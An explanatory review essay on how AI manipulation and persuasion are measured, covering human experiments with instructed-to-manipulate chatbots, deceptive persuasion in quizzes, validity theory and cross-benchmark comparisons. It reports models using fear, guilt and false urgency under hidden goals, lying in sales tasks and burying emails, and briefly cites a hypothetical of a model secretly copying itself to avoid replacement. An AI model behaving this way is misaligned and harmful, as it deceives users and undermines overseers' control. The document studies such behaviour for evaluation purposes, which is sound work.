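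Finance has the largest odds ratios, but the figure of 4.76 is high largely because the finance cards had little effect. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened the existing preference of 49% of people in finance, fewer than in policy (56%) or health (59%), but only 17% of people who read the finance cards strengthened theirs. If the finance cards had done as well as the policy cards, the ratio would have been about 1.1. The finance cards may have been unusually weak, or people may be slower to shift money between funds than to harden an opinion. The data can't separate these explanations because each domain had its own cards and its own task. The result for people who changed sides is more reliable, since the percentage who did so with the model was also highest in finance.

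The behaviour measures also need some care. The petition always matched the participant's final view, and the researchers counted signatures on the model's side, so some of the extra signatures follow directly from more participants switching to that side. The study's finance measure counts a bonus that participants stake on their own final plan. A conversation might raise it by making them more confident in that plan, even if the model had argued against it.

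The widely reported gap between India and the other two countries comes from pooled data that include the participants who read the cards. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. The model may have influenced them differently, or they may sign more petitions whatever they have just read. Comparing the model with the cards within each country, and then comparing the resulting odds ratios between countries, would distinguish these explanations. Indian participants also considered different policies and funds, which makes the countries harder to compare.

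The UK and US results were more alike. In the study's appendix, seven of the 12 comparisons between the two countries show no significant difference (the main text gives nine of 14). US participants were more likely than UK participants to donate and to strengthen their views in the policy experiments. This evidence supports the researchers' advice to test in the countries where people will use the model, but it doesn't establish that people in one country are easier to manipulate than people in another.

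### Tactics and their effects

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the model used eight tactics, which they call manipulative cues. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning another group were the most common. The others were false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, raising doubts about the person's surroundings, and raising doubts about their perception. An AI judge checked every model reply in the policy experiments for these cues and found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

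These are rates per reply, so a participant's chance of seeing at least one cue was higher. If cues occurred independently, five replies would contain at least one about 84% of the time at the higher rate and 37% at the lower. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would reduce both figures. Even so, the second model still used some manipulation, so the comparison is between a higher and a lower level of it.

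The judge agreed with experts 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts and laypeople didn't agree on these harder cases either. Agreement between experts and the judge was somewhat better, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 30.3% and 8.8% figures are therefore imprecise, but the gap between them is large enough that it is probably real.

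In the policy experiments, the model that used cues more than three times as often changed only slightly more minds, and the difference was not significant. Some individual cues were associated with more belief change and others with less. The researchers conclude that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy, and that developers should measure both.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with 233 people and GPT-4o in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their manipulative chatbot had a hidden goal of steering people to a harmful option, and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities associated with each person's personality. A second version also had a list of established psychological tactics, and it led almost exactly the same share of people to harmful choices. The list therefore added little to instructions that were already manipulative.

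The conclusion that propensity and efficacy can diverge is well supported, but it doesn't imply that manipulative tactics are ineffective. Gemini 3 Pro did at least marginally better with orders to manipulate on all 12 outcomes in the table, and three of the differences were significant (stronger preferences in finance, and both belief measures in health). In policy, 49% of participants changed sides with the orders and 46% without them, which is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 3 points worse to 10 points better. Although the experiment was large, it could not rule out a useful advantage from manipulation.

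The researchers also didn't count cues in finance or health, the two domains where instructing the model to manipulate made a significant difference. The cues may have caused that difference, but the instruction could have changed the conversation in other ways. Health participants rated the model instructed to manipulate as more knowledgeable than the one without the instruction (3.3 against 2.8 out of 5), which suggests that the instruction may have made it less cautious and more informative.

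The results for individual cues also do not show which cues work, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the cues. A model may use fear or guilt more often when a participant is resisting. Fear would then be associated with less belief change even if it made the model more persuasive. To find out which tactics work, an experimenter would have to assign them at random.

The same study includes a small test of simulation, in which language models played the participants. The cue rates roughly doubled, to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people converse. They could also prompt the model more aggressively in simulated conversations than with people. The ranking of the two conditions stayed the same, which fits the defence of simulation as a warning signal. But the rates were very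 different, which supports the objection that simulated rates are a poor guide to what a human user would meet.

### Whether belief change shows manipulation

The belief measures capture all persuasion, fair or unfair. The researchers use them and the behaviour measures as a proxy for harmful outcomes, but most outcomes in these experiments were not harmful. For example, someone who moves money from a risky fund to a steady one may be better off, and reasonable people disagree about high-speed rail.

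A hidden goal might be enough to make the influence manipulative. Shen and colleagues treat concealment as a central feature of manipulation, and contrast a model that secretly pursues an aim the user never agreed to with one that openly argues for a position. By this standard, both of the Gemini 3 Pro models were manipulating people even when every sentence was true. Akbulut and colleagues' definition supports the same conclusion, since they describe manipulation as subverting honesty and transparency, and hold that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. But none of the eight cues they counted covers a hidden goal, so their propensity figures may not count a truthful argument for an undisclosed aim. No participants talked to a model that announced its goal, so the experiment couldn't show how much the concealment mattered.

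Another solution is to use questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Successful deception therefore reduced the quiz taker's earnings.

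When the persuader argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Claude's advantage was 10.3 percentage points for deception and 3.5 for truthful persuasion, where the human score of 85.1% left little room for improvement. As odds ratios, the two advantages are closer, at roughly 1.5 and 1.4. The data are clear evidence that Claude could mislead people better than paid amateurs could, but weaker evidence that it was especially suited to deception.

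Participants can also agree with a persuader without being influenced by it. Someone who ignored the chat and guessed would pick the persuader's answer half the time. Liu and colleagues accounted for this by comparing participants who chatted with a persuader to people who took the quiz alone, and found that deceptive persuasion by Claude reduced accuracy.

This design links influence to harm much more firmly than a scale of support for a policy does. But it requires questions with a verifiable answer, which are rare in politics and personal life, where much of the concern about manipulation lies.

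### What a comparison with cards leaves out

Akbulut and colleagues' cards were themselves persuasive. In finance, for example, participants saw three arguments for one fund and three against the other. A model with an odds ratio of 1 therefore did as well as one-sided reading material, and may still have had an effect. In health, the odds ratio was 1.04, but 59% of people in that group strengthened their preference. Nobody in the study gave their view twice without reading or discussing anything, so it is impossible to say how many would have shifted anyway.

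A chatbot also differs from the cards in several ways at once, because it answers questions, adapts to the person and holds their attention for longer. The researchers suggest that the finance results were strong partly because talking to the model let people engage more deeply with the technical details. If so, some of the measured effect comes from a feature that would also make an honest chatbot useful.

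A neutral chatbot would separate the effect of the hidden goal from the effect of having a conversation. Sabour and colleagues included one in their experiment. Each scenario had one option designed to be best for the user and three designed to be harmful in different ways. In financial decisions, 28% of people who talked to the neutral chatbot moved to a harmful option, compared with 61% of those who talked to the manipulative one. (The abstract gives 36% and 62%, but 28% and 61% match the effect size in the results.) In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend, the figures were 13% and 42%.

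The neutral group shows two things that system cards could not. More than a quarter of people made a worse financial choice after talking to a chatbot instructed to help them, which the researchers think may reflect the model's own biases. This neutral chatbot also moved 32% of people to the best financial option, compared with 5% for the manipulative one, so much of the harm from manipulation in this experiment came from people missing good advice.

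Akbulut and colleagues included a neutral assistant in their simulated conversations, where it used manipulative cues in only 1.9% of replies, but they did not have human participants talk with it. Hackenburg and colleagues used a different control, in which participants talked with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political topic. This controls for the experience of chatting with an AI, but not for how much a person learns about the petition.

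Comparing a model with human persuaders helps show how much it adds to existing dangers. A fraudster or campaign can already hire people, and if the model is no better than they are, it mainly lowers the cost and increases the scale of persuasion. In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude's answer 67.5% of the time overall and a human's 59.9%. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no particular expertise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a stronger comparison group, which included professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, and found that AI was better at both changing attitudes and raising real donations.

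No single comparison can answer all of these questions. Comparing the model with cards that participants read is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants to know whether talking to its model influences people more than reading does. It can't show that the model is more dangerous than a human con artist, or that the model's hidden goal caused the effect.

### Paid participants, prompted models and small stakes

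Participants in online studies differ from ordinary users because researchers pay for their attention. Someone who finds a chatbot pushy can usually close the window, but a participant who does so may lose the fee. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it may be difficult to get people to engage like this outside a paid survey. But participants also tend to expect a trick. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful, a warning that targets of real deception rarely get.

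Ethical rules keep some of the most important people and situations out of experiments. Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone with a reported mental or physical health condition, and used hypothetical purchases and dilemmas. This was the right way to protect participants, but the study can't show how a manipulative chatbot would affect a person in crisis. Participants often failed to notice anything wrong. In the financial scenarios, 87% of those who talked to the manipulative chatbot that had no list of tactics considered it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

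The instructions also limit the conclusions because they gave both versions of Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal. The experiment can show what may happen when a company or a criminal misuses the model by giving it such a goal, but it does not estimate how often the model manipulates people who ask it ordinary questions. It also may not show the most the model could do. The researchers suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to its supplied information on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less helpful than in the other domains. The weak health results may therefore reflect the model's safeguards more than its ability.

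The stakes were small. In the UK and US versions of the finance task, participants could keep a bonus of £1 or $1 or invest it, and the invested amount might double, stay the same or fall by half. Even a cautious person might accept that bet, and 52% of the participants who read cards did. With a manipulative model, 62% did. This is evidence of influence over a minor choice, and applying it to a larger decision, such as how to invest a pension, would require further argument.

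Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe the distance between any online experiment and real life as a trade-off, and state that theirs caused no real-world harm. They also list what the experiment left out, including influence on groups and societies, the use of AI to write material for other campaigns, speech and video, highly personalised attacks on vulnerable people, and settings such as companionship and romance. King is less consistent. She is cautious about laboratory behaviour, but her article presents the study's materials as the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world".

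On the question of stakes, the researchers reply that it would be indefensible to cause serious harm for an experiment, so they look for small effects that could indicate larger ones. They add that a slight harm to each individual may amount to a large one across a society. The second point holds if the effect persists outside the study and reaches enough people. Whether small effects indicate larger ones depends on how susceptibility changes with the stakes. People may examine a chatbot's advice more carefully when their savings depend on it, but they may also be easier to manipulate when they are frightened, lonely or in debt. According to King, Google DeepMind is exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically, including conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

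## The case for an explicit argument behind every claim

Supporters of simulated tests and supporters of human experiments disagree about which kind of test to run. A third group starts from the conclusion a developer wants to publish and asks what would have to be true for the score to support it. On this measurement view, each interpretation of a score needs its own support, because no test is valid in itself. MakeMePay can support one statement about a model well and another poorly, and so can an experiment with 10,000 people.

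The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have long tried to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence.

### A network of predictions

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests can be checked against a single outcome. For example, an employer who gives applicants a block puzzle can check whether the high scorers turn out to be better workers. But no single outcome can settle whether a questionnaire measures anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, two of the committee's members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), set out what to do in such cases.

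Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. Suppose scores also correlate with fraternity members' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45), with how far electric shocks impair the student's thinking (0.55) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition could explain the sweating but not the whole pattern, so the near-zero correlations matter as well as the high ones.

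Cronbach and Meehl call the theory behind such predictions a nomological network, a set of laws that link a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. A researcher validates a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. A network for the ability to manipulate might predict that a model that is better at manipulation benefits more from knowing a target's weaknesses, and loses much of its advantage once the target learns the model's goal.

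This evidence convinces only people who accept the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, a result may convince the second that a test works and the first that it doesn't. Definitions of "manipulation" differ in the same way. A test that counts truthful arguments made for a hidden goal as manipulation would suit Shen and colleagues, who treat concealment as central, but not someone who reserves the word for pressure and lies.

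When a prediction fails, the test, the theory, or the experiment may be at fault. Suppose a model excels at MakeMePay but does no better than other models with human participants. Its developer could blame GPT-4o's performance as a stand-in for a person, the assumption that the same ability produces both results, or the small sums in the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl allow all three responses, but anyone who revises the test or the theory must then collect new data, and nobody can keep making the claim after repeated failures.

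They also doubt that a single number can express construct validity, though data can sometimes set limits. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is unrelated to creativity. If the same test has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, perhaps at least 36% of that variation is related to creativity. The related share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

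The same arithmetic applies to the persuasion test whose ranking of models had a correlation of 0.90 with general capability. If persuasive ability is defined as independent of general capability, at least 81% of the variation in that ranking is irrelevant. Few people would define it that way, but a developer has to choose a definition before deciding how much of the score to discount.

Cronbach and Meehl ask anyone who publishes a test to state the proposed interpretation, how well the evidence supports it, and the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement. They also require the evidence to be public so that others can offer alternative interpretations. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) similarly criticizes AI benchmark documentation for often leaving the construct undefined and giving little data on individual test items. In a persuasion test,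 the items are conversations. If a report gives a payment rate without transcripts, readers can't tell whether the model lied, flattered or simply asked.

### Validity as one overall judgement

Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validity as one of four kinds of validity. The other three concerned a test's content, how well it predicts present outcomes, and how well it predicts future ones. Samuel Messick, a researcher at the US testing organisation ETS, argued that there is only one kind. He made this argument in the book-length report *Validity* (1987) and in a 1989 chapter with the same title. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he describes validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score.

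Messick names two main threats to validity. The first is that a test may leave out important parts of the construct. MakeMePay, for example, covers one short conversation about a small sum and leaves out the trust a fraudster might build over weeks. The second is that something irrelevant to the construct may affect the scores. Difficult wording in a history exam lowers the marks of poor readers who know their history. In MakeMePay, a refusal can lower a capable model's score, and a target that plays along with the fiction can raise the score of any model that stays in character.

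Whether something is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct the test is meant to measure. In Messick's example, skill in explaining mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that US teaching standards describe. Likewise, a model's refusals are irrelevant to an evaluation of what it could do without its safeguards, but highly relevant to an evaluation of what its users will encounter.

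Messick thinks that directly studying the process behind a score may provide the most informative evidence. For a manipulation test, researchers could read the transcripts to see what came just before each payment, then replay those conversations without the flattery or the false deadline. If GPT-4o still paid, the tactic probably wasn't the cause.

Messick's most disputed step was to include the consequences of using a test in judging its validity. Because OpenAI rated o1 "Medium", it made the model refuse political persuasion tasks, which also affects people with honest reasons to ask for them. Under Messick's distinction, if the rating was accurate, the harm to those users is a matter of policy. If the rating was too high because GPT-4o plays along too readily, the harm results from a flaw in the measurement and counts against using the test in this way.

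### From score to decision in four steps

A developer who takes Messick seriously has a great deal to weigh and little guidance on where to begin. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a procedure with two stages: first state the claims that a particular use of the score involves, then evaluate them. The result is a validity argument, which usually contains four inferences. MakeMePay illustrates them:

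| Inference | Step in MakeMePay | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From a conversation to a recorded payment | Checks that the scorer recognises payments correctly |
| Generalisation | From 1,000 conversations to the rate in all games of this kind | A large sample, and similar results when the test is repeated |
| Extrapolation | From GPT-4o's payments to what the model could get from people | Human results for the same models |
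| Decision | From that ability to a risk rating and safeguards | Reasons for the threshold, and the likely effects of acting or not acting |

Laying out the steps shows where more work would help. MakeMePay does well on generalisation because its scores are so consistent. Another 10,000 games would make the payment rate more precise but would not reduce the doubt about whether the result applies to people. An experiment with human participants requires much less extrapolation, but researchers would still have to justify applying its results to ordinary users rather than paid volunteers, and to decisions about a pension rather than a £1 bonus.

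Doubts also accumulate along the chain. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four inferences, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

Kane does not count a poorly defined interpretation as valid, whatever data accompany it. A statement that a model "poses low manipulation risk" therefore fails at the first stage unless the developer explains what the model might do, to whom, and with which safeguards in place.

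### Whether the ability exists

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject the idea that validity is a judgement about arguments. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this definition, validity is a fact about the test, so a persuasive argument that a test is valid can still be wrong. Their earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, objects that Messick's concept of validity has grown to cover virtually everything about testing.

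For a manipulation test, this means first establishing that the attribute it is supposed to measure exists. "The ability to manipulate" might be one attribute of a model, a loose collection of separate skills, or simply general capability applied to people. If manipulation depends on both parties, as Akbulut and colleagues hold, some of what matters may not belong to the model at all. A score for the model alone would then be incomplete, because it would not specify whom the model was trying to manipulate.

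Testing the causal condition calls for an intervention. Researchers could train a model until human experiments confirmed that it had become more manipulative, then check whether its MakeMePay score also rose. They could also train a copy only to stay in character, which should not change the score if the game measures manipulation.

The two positions differ on a test that predicts well for the wrong reason. Suppose simulated scores predict human results only because more capable models do better at both. Under Kane's approach, the score could be accepted as a warning signal, because that use requires only prediction. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, the test would be useful but would not measure manipulation. The difference matters if a developer then trains a model to be less manipulative without making it less capable, because the score would stay high and the prediction would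 fail.

A validity argument can include the causal requirement. When a developer claims that a score reflects an ability, one inference to defend is that the ability exists and causes the score.

### From psychology to AI benchmarks

These ideas reached AI partly through research on algorithmic fairness. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), Jacobs and Wallach showed that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target. For instance, a metric called "fairness" might record only whether a system makes errors equally often for two groups.

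Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made the same criticism of benchmarks with more general names in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book about a museum that promises to show everything in the world but consists of arbitrary rooms. Many people treated ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as a measure of general vision, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as a measure of general language understanding. The researchers argue that no finite set of data can measure such general abilities, and that designers chose the tasks for convenience, without a theory of the ability in question.

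ImageNet had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular earlier collections, and Raji and colleagues think its size helped it pass as general. Readers could make the same mistake about CogManip. Its 1,000 scenarios cover many more situations than one payment game, but one model wrote most of them, and they are not a representative sample of the situations in which a chatbot might manipulate someone.

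Salaudeen and colleagues used the psychological theories to explain how to choose evidence for a claim. If the claim is about what the test measured, a developer mainly has to show that the test covers the relevant material and that the result holds in the setting the claim refers to. If the claim is about a different measurable outcome, the developer has to show that the score predicts that outcome. A claim about a construct requires the most evidence: the developer has to show convergent validity, discriminant validity, and a score that reflects the construct's internal structure.

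Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. High accuracy is good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects, though the set may neglect some topics. Claiming that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general requires results from other formats, and claiming that it has general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond human specialisms requires far more evidence than any quiz can provide. Salaudeen and colleagues add that nobody has yet developed an explicit nomological network for AI constructs, which they consider vital for claims about abilities as general as reasoning. Developers who make claims about manipulation therefore lack an agreed theory from which to derive predictions.

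### What 445 benchmarks reported

*Measuring what Matters* examined how often benchmark designers follow such advice. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, which a keyword search reduced to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that did not test language models with a new benchmark, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each one, including how it defined the phenomenon, chose its tasks, scored the results and justified its conclusions.

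| What the articles reported | Share |
|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, so only about 41% of the articles gave a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

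The team makes eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify construct validity. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test material or something close to it. It could affect MakeMeSay because the UK AI Security Institute's version is open source and later models may have been trained on text about the game.

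The team demonstrates its checklist on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid test of performance on such problems, but find the evidence less clear for claims about logical reasoning based on the same results.

Most articles behind these percentages had one main reviewer, and agreement on the 46 that two people reviewed was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, such as those OpenAI first reports in its system cards. The review records only what authors reported, so a benchmark with no reported evidence of validity may still be valid. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the review that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading.

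### Describing an action and taking it

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that these answers are unlikely to represent how an AI agent behaves. An agent is a language model inside a "scaffold", software that feeds it information and turns its output into actions such as sending an email or running code.

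They illustrate the difference with an invented case. In a questionnaire, a model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. A real agent in that position would see a lunch invitation, a cheerful email about an upgrade, the fire safety policy and a folder of files. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its own replacement, and nobody would offer it a yes-or-no choice. The two situations differ in inputs, available actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing, so inferring actions from answers requires evidence that questionnaires don't provide. They call their own evidence preliminary and the matter an open empirical question.

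Part of this criticism doesn't apply to persuasion tests, because persuasion often consists of text. A model that sends GPT-4o a message using guilt in MakeMePay has carried out the tactic, whereas a model that says it would copy itself has only described an action. But a sales agent might look up a customer's history, choose when to write and follow up for weeks, none of which is tested by a single conversation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also identify a second assumption, that behaviour in one situation carries over to others. This assumption can fail if a model recognises a test and behaves differently, which can happen in games and human experiments too.

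### Objections and the option of claiming less

Full validation is slow, and a developer might replace a model before it was half finished. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, calls validation a monumental task on the broad view of validity, especially if it extends to unintended consequences. It adds that after a century of theory, the amount of evidence required remains unclear. Even in psychology, few researchers test their measures against a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*.

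Kane's approach requires less evidence, because a developer only has to support the claims it makes. Some of that evidence also applies to later models. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a questionnaire that predicts careers from people's interests. They argue that its success with one occupation is little evidence that it works for others, but that if thirty of its scores had proved accurate, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first. A simulated test that had correctly predicted results with human participants for many earlier models would deserve similar trust with a new one, at least until models changed in some important way.

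There is also no gold standard to check a score against, because nobody has a record of how much each model manipulates people in daily life. Raji and colleagues quote Bowman and Dahl, who know of no simple test of whether a benchmark is valid. Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validation for this situation, and they compare it to the history of the thermometer. People first trusted a column of mercury because it roughly matched how hot things felt. They came to trust it over touch because it was more consistent, gave regular melting points and fitted a theory of heat. Small human experiments could provide a similar first check on persuasion tests. But people came to rely on the thermometer because its readings formed a regular pattern, and persuasion tests have so far agreed poorly with one another.

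Critics could also use the standard to reject any finding, because they can always name another country, another tactic or a longer conversation that the researchers left out. A company could dismiss an alarming result this way and go ahead with a release. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, describes validity as "a matter of degree, not all or none". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts this into practice by grading studies as reasonable, to be treated with caution, or insufficient. A new kind of study can be graded reasonable even if no similar test exists for comparison, provided the study acknowledges the gap.

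The evidence a claim needs should also depend on the decision it supports. Cronbach and Meehl would let an unvalidated test suggest ideas for further checking but not settle a final decision. Even a doubtful warning can justify another experiment, but a developer who releases a model because of a low score needs a stronger argument.

Developers can also meet the standard without extra research by narrowing the claim instead of enlarging the test. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a test too weak for a broad conclusion can still support a narrower one, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young exempt questionnaires from their criticism when nobody uses the answers to predict behaviour in deployment. OpenAI, for example, could report only how often GPT-4o paid o1, which would be accurate.

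A developer still has to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards, and that decision depends on what the model could do to people. If the system card makes only a narrow claim about the test results, but the company acts on a broader claim about what the model could do to people, the company is still overreaching, and outsiders can't examine its reasoning. Under Kane's approach, the company would have to defend that inference as well, or admit that the test played no part in its decision.

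## Whether different tests agree, and what refusals do to scores

A developer who uses one test score to make a claim about manipulation in general assumes that models have a general property that the test measures. That property could be ability, meaning how well a model manipulates when it tries, or willingness, meaning how readily it tries, whether or not someone asks it to. If either is a stable property of a model, models that score high on one test should usually score high on others. Two studies from 2026 checked this by giving the same models several tests.

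### Six environments with little in common

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, by Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, reports on 13,590 scenarios in six environments. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In each environment, the researchers varied the instructions (from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission), the incentive and the difficulty. They defined difficulty as how much a model needs manipulation to succeed. In the sales task, for example, a model answers a buyer's five factual questions. At the highest difficulty, the product is defective, so honest answers lose the sale.

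| Environment | What counts as manipulation | Factor with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating the value of a share by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Village commons | Keeping tokens out of a common pool | Instructions |
| Inbox triage | Burying emails on a topic the company wants hidden | Instructions |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false answer | Difficulty |
| Sales | Giving misleading or false answers | Difficulty |
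| Committee | Inflating the private rating of a favoured candidate | Difficulty |

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much each manipulated when the instructions allowed it, and compared the rankings from every environment except inbox triage, which they added later. The correlations for the ten pairs of environments averaged 0.055. Four were negative, the lowest being −0.60 between debate and the village game, and none was above 0.55. The researchers conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

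Six models are too few to support a conclusion that strong. At that sample size, a correlation between two rankings has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so neither the −0.60 nor the 0.55 is strong evidence by itself. The environments also measure different things. A model's debate score depends on whether jurors change their minds, which is efficacy, while its bargaining score depends on whether it lies, which is propensity. The committee score comes from a private rating the model submits before any discussion, so it measures bias but not influence on others. A model can score high in the village game just by keeping its tokens, which is selfish but not necessarily misleading. Rankings on such different measures could disagree even if a general tendency to manipulate existed.

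The finding about what drives manipulation has better support, because the researchers used it to predict results in a new environment. In the first five environments, difficulty mattered most where the task was to distort facts or judgements, and instructions or incentives mattered most where the model had to misstate its intentions or act against others' interests. The researchers classed the sixth environment, inbox triage, as the second kind of task and registered three predictions before running it. All three held, and instructions had about six times as much effect as difficulty. A developer who varied only the instructions would therefore learn a good deal from the inbox task and little from the sales task. However, the difference between the two kinds of task is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six environments (p = 0.106).

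The models also differed widely in what they agreed to do in the inbox task. With explicit permission, Llama buried emails on the sensitive topic 72 percentage points more often than other emails. Claude buried almost none under any instructions. GPT-5.5 buried a few when the instructions appealed to self-interest, but none when they openly allowed manipulation.

### Nine tests on fifteen models

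The comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues covers more models (fifteen) and more tests (nine). Five are frontier models: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5. The other ten are smaller or older, down to Llama 3.2 3B. One test, in which a model defends a wrong answer in a debate, gave inconsistent scores (a reliability of 0.74), partly because the researchers had capped message length. They left this test out of most of the analysis.

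Each test has its own units, such as dollars or points on a questionnaire, so the researchers compared rankings instead of scores. Spearman's correlation, written ρ, depends on d, the difference between a model's places in two rankings of n models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose two tests would rank five models identically, but the best model refuses the second test and scores zero. It drops four places and each of the others moves up one. The squared differences in rank add up to 16 + 4 = 20, so Spearman's ρ falls from 1 to 0 (1 − 120 ÷ 120). Among fifteen models, the same refusal would lower ρ only to about 0.63.

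Random error in the scores lowers ρ too. To estimate the correlation without that error, researchers divide ρ by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. For example, the test with subjective claims and the test about eating less meat have a correlation of 0.56, and their reliabilities are 0.98 and 0.82:

0.56 ÷ √(0.98 × 0.82) ≈ 0.62

Dementaviciute and colleagues corrected for unreliability using the lower end of each reliability's confidence interval. This gives the largest correction, which raises the correlation for this pair of tests to about 0.68. That is still slightly below 0.7, a common standard for two measures of the same construct, and most other pairs agree less.

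Across the eight reliable tests, the average correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.50. Correcting for random error raised the average only to 0.29, so such error explains little of the disagreement. No two tests correlated above 0.73, and seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

Agreement between tests depended on what they measured and which models were tested. The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three tests of manipulation averaged 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational persuasion tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 across the ten smaller or older models and 0.00 across the five frontier models. Much of the overall agreement arose because the smallest models did badly on most tests, but safety frameworks mainly concern the strongest models.

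These breakdowns are much less certain than the overall result. The figure of 0.03 comes from only three pairs of tests. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and none showed a significant difference after correction for the number of attempts. The split between rational persuasion and manipulation had a p-value of 0.036 before correction and 0.39 after. The figure for frontier models depends on five models, so one model's refusals can erase the agreement between two tests. All the results apply only to the adapted tests, because the researchers did not rerun any of the originals in full.

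### What general capability explains

Some pairs of tests may agree because capable models do well on both. To check this, Dementaviciute and colleagues compared each test's ranking of the models with their general capability scores.

| Test | Type | Correlation with capability | Correlation with the other tests' average ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective claim | Rational persuasion | 0.90 | 0.59 |
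| Written justification | Rational persuasion | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Eating less meat | Rational persuasion | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Rewriting a text | Rational persuasion | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Harmless request | Rational persuasion | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MakeMeSay | Manipulation | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| MakeMePay | Manipulation | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| False claim | Manipulation | −0.57 | −0.37 |

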